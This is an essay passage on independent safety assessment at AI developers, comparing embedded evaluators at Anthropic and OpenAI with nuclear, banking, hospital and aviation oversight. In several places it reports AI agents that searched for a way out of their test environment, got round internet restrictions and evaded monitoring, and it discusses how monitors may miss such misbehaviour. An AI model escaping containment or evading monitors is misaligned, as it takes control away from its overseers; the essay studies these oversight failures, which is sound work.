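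The architecture exclusion could matter even if Anthropic applies it strictly, because a network's design affects how much of the model's reasoning a monitor can read. An evaluator who can't ask about the design may have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic again compared the arrangement to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get whole teams. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

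The 65 examiners at JPMorgan show that a large team doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Two resident inspectors can cover a nuclear plant, but they can call on specialists at a regional office and have written standards to inspect against. METR's six reviewers have to work out what to look for as they go.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations and promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted by ITPro). The protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

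Apollo Research has the longest fixed-term assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. It can look at training code, data and intermediate versions of models, but it and OpenAI have to agree on which models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, and may redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it has agreed not to do either simply because a finding is unfavourable.

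METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. A separate METR assessment would check whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour, but as of November the two organisations had agreed on it only provisionally.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most complete account of any of the four contracts. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, many records of earlier training and test runs, and safety-case documents. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers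 the cost of computing. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions. The contract also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under the same terms, Transluce could not have told the public anything about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

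The pilot's most useful rule for outsiders is that Transluce can ask for more access as it works and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Nuclear inspectors don't need such a list because the plant can't refuse them access.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to find faults during training. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do more for safety than any of the others, but its work is not an independent assessment of OpenAI.

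### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

In September, Altman pledged access like an employee's, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. thezvi notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House agreement but not Altman's stronger promise, and he worries that the company is quietly retreating from that promise. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody had forced it to do anything.

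Critics focus on the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. By contrast, a nuclear plant worker can speak to the resident inspector without the worker's manager finding out.

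OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also has a reason for caution that nuclear plants lack, because a few stolen pages about a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor, while a reactor log would be of little use. This justifies screening assessors and controlling documents. It is a weaker reason to control which employees may describe a safety problem to an assessor OpenAI has already screened, especially after the company dismissed three researchers in October in a dispute over contacts with outsiders.

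Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they examine. It also cites a footnote, which is real, in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's tone with care.

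The magazine also reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's earlier investigation, after the Hugging Face attack. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at a minute each would take about 146 eight-hour days, and the three had 18 days between them. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as clearly less reliable than a human researcher's. Longer stays would help with this problem, whatever their effect on evaluators' independence.

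Researchers had proposed stronger arrangements before OpenAI announced its own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover how developers monitor their agents, what the agents can access, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots touch on all three, but they last only six weeks or four months.

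Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audit findings to expire when the system changes. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would all benefit from a larger market for audits. The proposal would also impose obligations on these organisations, including oversight by a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

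| Reviewer | Access | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO teams | About two weeks every two years, across the whole plant | The utilities, through INPO | Nobody | Nobody by law, though the insurer and other chief executives apply pressure |
| NRC resident inspectors | Permanent, equal to an employee's | The utilities pay the NRC, which pays the inspectors | The NRC | The NRC, which can close the plant |
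| Bank examiners | All year, to almost any record | Mostly the banks, through fees to the regulators | The regulators publish formal orders but keep grades secret | The regulators, through orders and fines |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | METR has a policy of taking no payment from developers for evaluations | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic's own leaders |
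| OpenAI's assessors | Agreed models and questions, for a limited time | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI pays for its computing | The assessors, after redactions | OpenAI's executives and its board's safety committee |

The two AI arrangements in the table publish more than INPO does, but they have much less power to compel a company than the regulators do. Anthropic could ignore a damning report from METR and lose only some of its reputation, and it could also decline to renew the arrangement. INPO had no legal power either, but a utility that ignored it still had to deal with the NRC.

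In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its systems. Unlike the four assessors, his lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over records, but only because he believes the harm has already happened.

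## Testing whether the collaboration reduces harm

Evaluators who work inside an AI developer can report what they see, but they can't see the accidents the company would have had without them. To find out whether an arrangement prevents harm, researchers have to compare places that use it with similar places that don't, or with the same places before they adopted it. Hospitals offer the best-measured cases, because surgeons operate on hundreds of millions of people a year, and enough patients die or fall ill afterwards for researchers to see a change within months.

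### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that requires an operating team to stop and talk before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the anaesthetist raises any worries about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile. People with different jobs therefore tell one another about dangers while they can still act, as chemists and toxicologists do over a longer period on a drug team.

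*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

A before-and-after study like this can show that results changed but can't establish why. The study lasted less than a year, so a general improvement in surgery is unlikely to explain much of the fall, and the patients in the two periods were similar. But the researchers could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied. The result held when they adjusted for whether an observer was in the room, but the hospitals knew about the study either way.

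It is also unclear how much of the gain came from talking. After one hospital adopted the checklist, its complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, and the share of patients needing antibiotics who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. A manager might have achieved much of that by changing where and when nurses gave the drug.

Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one, covering more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

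These figures are consistent with a modest benefit. The plausible range for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the small fall in deaths was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. But the range excludes a reduction close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported their own compliance, which was 92% at first and never below 98% after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. When a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, its teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose teams did so. Urbach and colleagues think much of that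 difference in deaths reflects which patients got the full checklist.

They also point out that the ministry did not require team training. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had run an educational programme or something similar, so a lack of preparation can't be the whole explanation. The earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit, because staff worked harder while researchers studied them and hospitals with disappointing results were less likely to publish. The Ontario researchers also relied on administrative records, which can miss complications but are much less likely to miss deaths.

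When an AI developer reports a safety review before every launch, outsiders learn that the meeting took place, but not whether anyone raised difficult issues in it. The same is true when an Ontario hospital reports 98% compliance.

### Studies with a comparison group

The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, trained whole surgical teams together using methods adapted from crew resource management in aviation. Hospitals closed their operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could learn to challenge one another about risks. Afterwards, the teams had to hold checklist-guided briefings and debriefings, and trainers coached them by telephone every quarter for a year.

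Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received medical team training with 34 that were still waiting for it (*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, 2010). Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained group and by 7% in the other. The comparison group helps separate the effect of the training from improvements that should help both groups, such as a better drug.

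The trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, though, at 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15 in the untrained ones, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with unusually bad results one year tend to do better the next whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The researchers therefore compared hospitals with similar starting death rates, sizes and other characteristics. In this comparison, deaths still fell about 50% faster in the trained hospitals, a much smaller advantage than in the raw figures.

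The hospitals were not assigned at random either. Regional directors ranked their preferred training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals most willing to change may have gone first. Deaths fell by about a further 0.5 per 1,000 operations with each extra quarter of training, which would be expected whether the training worked or keen hospitals simply started early. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, reported that complications fell too, but they studied the same programme, so their result has the same weaknesses.

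*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order, a few weeks apart. The specialties still waiting for the checklist served as the comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but chance could explain that difference.

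The 11.5% covers only operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist, about three-quarters of the total. If every operation after the checklist's introduction is counted, the fall was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The lottery had only five specialties to put in order, so it could not balance everything. For example, orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases before the checklist and 55% afterwards, and the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. The trial is still better evidence than the 2009 study that the checklist can reduce complications when hospitals introduce it carefully.

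Pooling studies has not settled whether surgical checklists reduce harm. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2018) combined earlier results and found 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications for patients whose teams used a checklist. The individual results varied far more than chance would produce, and the paper acknowledges that hospitals with routine checklists may simply give better care in general. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias that the studies share. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization*, a review of 25 studies, included only two randomised trials. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of the 18 studies that measured them, and none of those four was from a developed country. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three pooled analyses, all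 favourable, and rated confidence in their results as "critically low".

### Why better wards can record more errors

All these researchers counted deaths or complications, which are hard to hide. Companies more often count incidents, and the count depends on whether people admit to them.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson worked with a team studying drug errors in hospitals. She surveyed the staff of eight units about their leaders and teamwork, expecting the better-led units to make fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reported that the better-led units had recorded more errors. The rate of detected errors differed roughly tenfold between units. Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, checked this by observing the units and interviewing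 staff. The units he described as most open were generally those with the most recorded errors.

Edmondson's study can't prove that the open units were safer, because it covered only eight units and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. But it shows that a manager who rewards the unit with the fewest reported errors may be rewarding the one where people are most afraid to report them.

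According to "Engineering a Safety Culture", a chapter of James Reason's 1997 book, safety reports from British Airways pilots more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. One would hope to see this if pilots had begun to report small problems and the airline was fixing them. However, the airline rated the severity of the reports itself, and a company that wanted a good trend could gradually become more lenient.

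A count that doesn't rely on staff reports helps show whether a rise in reports reflects more danger or just more reporting. British Airways also scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for unsafe events, whether or not a pilot had reported them. An AI developer could use its automated monitors in a similar way. If the monitors detect 40 attempts by agents to leave their test environment in one quarter and staff report 10 of them, staff have reported 25% of the known cases. If the monitors detect another 40 attempts the next quarter and staff report 30, the number of reports has tripled but the danger has probably stayed the same.

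### Surveys at American nuclear plants

In a 2014 study, Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes of the NRC and Kenneth Koves of INPO compared what nuclear workers said about safety with how their plants performed. They used a survey of 2,876 employees at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear power site in the United States. The survey covered topics such as whether managers took safety seriously and whether people felt free to raise concerns. Sites with better scores tended to have better safety records in the same year, but the link with the following year's records was less consistent.

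The correlations were small to moderate. With 63 sites, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.25 to count as statistically significant, and at that level the survey accounts for only about 6% of the differences in performance between plants. A correlation of 0.4 would account for 16%. A survey like this might help a regulator choose which plants to look at more closely, but it can't predict which one will have trouble.

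The direction of causation is also unclear. Workers who speak up may prevent breakdowns, but a breakdown may also bring extra inspectors, long shifts and blame, and workers may then rate their managers lower. An owner short of money could cause both the breakdowns and the low ratings. Comparing survey scores with the next year's performance only partly solves this, because a plant with old pumps this year will probably still have them next year. Repeated surveys would be more informative, because researchers could see whether scores usually fall before performance does.

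### What outsiders have measured at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and no company did better in the December edition. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' written risk policies in 2025, partly on whether they encouraged staff to speak up. No company scored above 35%.

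Both methods let outsiders compare companies on the same questions, but companies score well mainly for what they write down. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Fifteen months later, it dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni. The dismissals don't prove that the policy failed, but readers of the index could not have learned from OpenAI's marks how it would treat staff in a dispute like theirs.

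Assessments from 2026 come closer to examining what happens at work, though none has measured collaboration directly. METR's criticisms of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report could apply equally to a survey about safety culture. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refused, which would give outsiders one concrete measure of cooperation.

### Measures a developer could collect now

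A developer can't wait for serious incidents to show whether its arrangement works. If it has four a year and a new arrangement halves that rate, it would need about 11 years of records before the change and 11 after to have an 80% chance of telling the improvement from luck.

An evaluation can measure the steps that should lead to fewer incidents rather than the incidents themselves. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) took this approach to the Norwegian trial in *Causal analysis of world health organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, on the theory that careful use of the checklist would improve care and so reduce complications. For AI, the steps might be that someone notices a danger, tells a person who can act, and gets a decision that changes the plan.

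| Measure | What to record | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from concern to decision | The date someone first raised the concern and the date a named person decided | Mark concerns "noted" and close them | Ask the person who raised the concern whether she got an answer |
| Share of objections that changed a plan | The plan before and after each objection | Log trivial objections, or put items in the plan just to give them up | Rate how serious each objection is before the decision |
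| Who raised them | Role and team, without names | Ask friendly colleagues to file a few | Compare the list with who had access to the model |
| Staff survey | Whether people held back a concern in the past three months, and why | Run it just after bonuses, or hint at the right answers | Have an outsider run it and include people who have left |
| Share of detected incidents that staff also reported | Monitor records alongside staff reports | Make the monitor less sensitive | Plant test incidents |

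Managers can easily misread time to decision if they count only settled concerns. If a company settles ten concerns within a week and leaves ten others open for three months, its average for settled concerns is under a week. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, and their warnings would have been missing from such an average unless somebody had recorded a decision.

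The share of objections that change a plan has no ideal value. If it is close to zero, managers are probably ignoring safety staff, but if it is close to 100%, staff may be raising only the objections they expect to win. A sudden change in the share is more informative than its level, especially just before a launch. If every objection comes from the safety team, capability staff may be relying on that team to notice problems.

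Survey results should be reported with their response rate. If 60% of staff answer and 10% of those say they held back a concern, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on the people who didn't answer. The most worried employees may be the least likely to respond, particularly in a small team where a manager could guess who wrote what.

No published experiment seems to have compared embedded with independent safety staff, in AI or in an older industry. The randomised Gujarat study of pollution auditors is perhaps the closest, but all the auditors were outsiders. An AI developer could run a small experiment on the Norwegian model, drawing lots for the order in which six research groups receive an embedded safety researcher. One group would receive a researcher every two months, while an independent team continued to review all six. The lottery would stop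 managers from choosing to start with the most cooperative group. The company could see whether decisions came faster and whether fewer people held back concerns, but it would not know whether it had prevented a disaster.

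## Judging which practices carry over to AI

An AI developer could run an experiment to test whether embedding safety researchers works, but it can't test every practice it might borrow. It usually has to judge beforehand whether a rule from submarines or hospitals will work on an AI model. Ontario's hospitals copied the surgical checklist but may have missed the conversation that made it useful elsewhere. A manager can avoid that mistake by asking what conditions made a practice work in its original industry and whether the same conditions hold in AI. Five conditions matter in most of the older industries.

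The people running a safety program need a known list of hazards. The Navy could keep SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, narrow because it knew which hazards it had to address. An AI developer can list some hazards, such as an agent leaving its test environment, but it finds others only by running the model.

An approval also depends on the product staying the same. Boeing breached good practice when it made MCAS stronger but kept the old assessment. AI products routinely change after approval, because developers update their models often and customers can connect an unchanged model to a new tool that lets it do far more.

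These practices depend on people surviving failures and being able to study them. Airlines learn from near misses because the crew can explain what happened. The practices also depend on someone outside the company having power over it. Pfizer could not easily have ignored its monitoring committee while the FDA was watching, and utilities that ignored INPO still faced the NRC and an insurer.

The last condition is time. The Navy took 22 years after creating SUBSAFE to make its safety office independent.

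A practice may still carry over to AI when a condition it depends on is missing, because a company can sometimes create that condition, for instance by freezing a model while outsiders test it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that researchers learn something useful when a difference between the technologies shows why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, though critics often dismiss such comparisons because the technologies differ so much.

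### Byrnes on getting it right the first time

AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that AI lacks the most basic condition for these practices to carry over. He argued this in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply to Joshua Achiam, the former leader of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. In 2021 Achiam called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. He later proposed hundreds of pages of documentation on how a model should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

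Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. He says he is no expert on high reliability, but his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says these engineers know exactly what a device must do and under what conditions. They build mathematical models that predict how the whole device will perform from the tolerances of its parts. Then they shake it, heat it and irradiate it, and compare many measurements with the predictions. If a device survives the shaking but vibrates differently from the prediction, the engineers have misunderstood something and keep investigating.

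His colleagues could specify a sensor completely. It had to report one quantity every so many milliseconds, within set limits of noise and drift. Byrnes compares this with an artificial general intelligence that someone asks to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994, because Amazon's later cloud-computing business did not yet exist even as an idea. People would pay for such a system because it could do things they had not thought of.

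Byrnes still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for AI developers, because he thinks people will get no second attempt once artificial general intelligences are spreading around the world and could entrench their own power. The spacecraft's sensor similarly had to work on its first trip into the sun's atmosphere, which nobody could rehearse. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the methods to AI, though perhaps the specification would describe the system's motives instead of its actions. He also thinks that the companies lack the culture and time for this kind of engineering, and mostly don't even want to do it.

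Some people hope that AI will improve gradually enough for developers to correct mistakes as they go. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by testing one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. The small tests would go well but reveal little about whether the full-size bomb would ignite it.

Readers replied that developers could still make narrower things reliable. One suggested ensuring that a single answer from a model resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time, and pointed out that car makers' engineering helps even though it does not solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this to a plan that would be fine for cars that stay on a dry indoor track below 10 kilometres an hour. He distinguishes reliability, doing a task well in known conditions, from robustness, continuing to do it well when conditions change. Nobody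 had yet made a language model that people could not trick into breaking its rules.

Another reader, with long experience of large cloud systems, added that each further improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9% requires much greater sacrifices, including features the company can't add and changes it can't make quickly. This reader expected any company willing to make those sacrifices to lose to its competitors.

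Other replies proposed specifying only what must never happen. One drew on the work of Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who wrote about SUBSAFE. If lightning must never strike a machine, its engineers can treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, without having to foresee everything else the machine might do. Byrnes had already written that a system that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages for a system that obeys the spirit, but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys either the letter or the spirit.

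His answer is convincing when the system itself has to follow the rule. But the engineer worried about lightning keeps the machine indoors, which works without the machine following any rule. A developer can likewise run an agent on computers with no network connection. Another reader suggested a switch, separate from any network, that would cut the power to a data centre. Engineers understand such a switch far better than a model. It still needs someone who knows when to use it, and OpenAI had no such person during the Hugging Face attack.

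Another reply was that developers will run many copies of a model and can have them check one another. A shared cause of error would undo most of the benefit, as it would with an aircraft's two control channels. Copies of a model share almost everything, including any flaw in their training, so different models, or ordinary software with fixed rules, would make better checkers.

### Robinson's call for nuclear and aviation experts

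David Robinson agrees with Byrnes that trial and error has to end, but is more hopeful about where to find the alternative. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that he isn't a programmer. His job was largely to explain the models to people outside the company.

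He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thought this had worked for chatbots but was too risky for agents that act in the world. The excerpt in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as wanting "something much closer to perfection the first time". He wrote that AI companies did not know how to achieve this, "but other people do". According to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI*, a Polish news report, he noted that OpenAI lacked safety specialists from aviation and nuclear power.

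In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gave the example of a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box before a flight. Her mistake doesn't cause a crash because airlines have other safeguards. He said that government could make such safeguards an expectation. His earlier essay put more weight on culture than on new rules or laws, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

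A nuclear engineer could help OpenAI prevent the mechanic's kind of error. She knows how to arrange work so that no one person can accidentally connect a test environment to the internet, and how to prove every month that an emergency shutdown works. She isn't trained to predict what a model will do when nobody is watching. Robinson seems to accept this limit. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he also called for new science on that question. He told WBOI that if a model becomes better at escaping than people are at containing it, "we need it to want to do the right thing". Byrnes is asking how anyone could make sure that a model wants this.

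### Perrow, the high-reliability researchers and Leveson

Accident researchers have long disagreed about whether people can run some technologies safely at all. After Three Mile Island, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that if a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures are bound to combine at times into an accident nobody could have foreseen. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" and concluded that people should not build such systems if the accidents would be catastrophic.

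He also warned that extra safety equipment adds complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion than Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to escape his rule, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited these high-reliability organisations with agreeing that safety and performance both matter, having a culture that lets people close to the work make decisions, constantly learning from near misses, and keeping plenty of backup.

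*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rejects both positions. It argues that the supposed exceptions never had Perrow's problem. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied these organisations had themselves written that the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". They had also watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather. NASA, by contrast, launched shuttles for two decades without fully understanding why foam fell off the tank.

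Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow for considering only redundancy as a way to improve safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can limit harm without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive methods, which conflicts with Robinson's call for "layers of redundancy".

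By their standard, an AI developer is much more like the shuttle programme than air traffic control, because nobody has nearly complete technical knowledge of a large model. Copying the habits of a carrier's crew would therefore not be enough. But developers can choose how tightly to connect their systems. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents could exchange messages before the Hugging Face attack. The company could borrow from air traffic control by running agents in small groups with no shared storage, and by making each group wait for a person's approval before it contacts anything outside. Capability staff would have to accept that this would make the agents slower and less useful.

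### Papers that apply past disasters to AI

Some researchers think AI developers are already repeating the history of NASA and Boeing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identifies four mechanisms. Schedule pressure discourages caution. People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee. The paper finds signs of all four in AI, where the developers mostly define and run the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

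Because people can drift into danger while following every rule, Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone would help. Their most practical proposal is for staged releases, where a company offers a model to a few users and then to more. If the release widens unless somebody finds a fault, safety staff have to prove that the model is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to prove danger. Barkett and colleagues would require evidence at each stage that the model is safe, and would let someone outside the chain of managers who want to ship halt the release.

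The paper's three cases are all disasters, so they can't show how many organisations under similar pressure avoid one. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the evidence from AI fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, it suggests checking what prompts each revision of a safety policy. A company that is learning should change its policy after new safety information, while one that is drifting should change it after a competitor's move.

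In 2026, OpenAI published its training guidelines after an agent got round its internet restrictions, which looks like learning. The same year, Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors, which looks more like drift. Two examples are too few to settle the question, but a researcher could sort every published revision into learning or drift.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, dispute the assumption that AI is too new for existing safety science. They argue that safety depends on how people, software and incentives work together, and that a good model score, such as a high AUC (a common measure of how well a model tells cases apart), is not enough. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which similarly argued that car makers, and not only reckless drivers, were responsible for road deaths.

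One example is a model that selected patients in American hospitals for extra care. Its developers used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias and still missed it. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the bias, because they had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

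Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" itself as speculation that distracts from real systems. The Hugging Face attack partly supports them, since OpenAI's test environment and monitoring failed along with the model. But the agents also searched for a way out, which faulty equipment does not do. Computer security is a better precedent here than most of the disasters in the paper, because Microsoft's engineers designed their products expecting somebody to attack them.

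### Whether companies have time to change

In 2023, Raymond Arnold doubted that AI companies could change their culture quickly enough. His essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* examines a plan in which a company uses weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and stops whenever the next step looks too dangerous. The plan works only if the company can stop. Based on his experience as a manager, Arnold expected that idle staff would take up the attention of managers who needed to think. Employees who feared for their jobs would press for work to resume, and researchers who disagreed with the pause could leave and continue the same work elsewhere.

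Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals in Iowa, reported a large fall in serious safety events over eight years, which gives some idea of how long change takes. The report may not be reliable, because it was vague about what it counted. Hospitals also have an advantage over AI developers, because their staff can see when a patient comes to harm. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has given even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2030, which would leave AI developers less time than Genesis needed.

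Arnold thought laboratories working on dangerous germs were a closer comparison. Someone who had worked in one told him that staff generally did as little safety work as they could get away with, and that managers tried to have their experiments placed in the lowest risk category. An AI developer that decides for itself whether its model counts as "High" or "Critical" faces the same temptation to choose a lower rating.

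The pauses of 2026 went better than Arnold's essay would suggest, but they lasted days or weeks, and he worried mainly about a pause with no end date. His advice to plan the work of capability staff in advance is still useful. When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 of them to security and alignment.

### Self-driving cars as the nearest test

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a test of these ideas, because they depend on learned software whose behaviour nobody can specify completely, they can kill people, and companies have competed hard to release them.

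On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the woman in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

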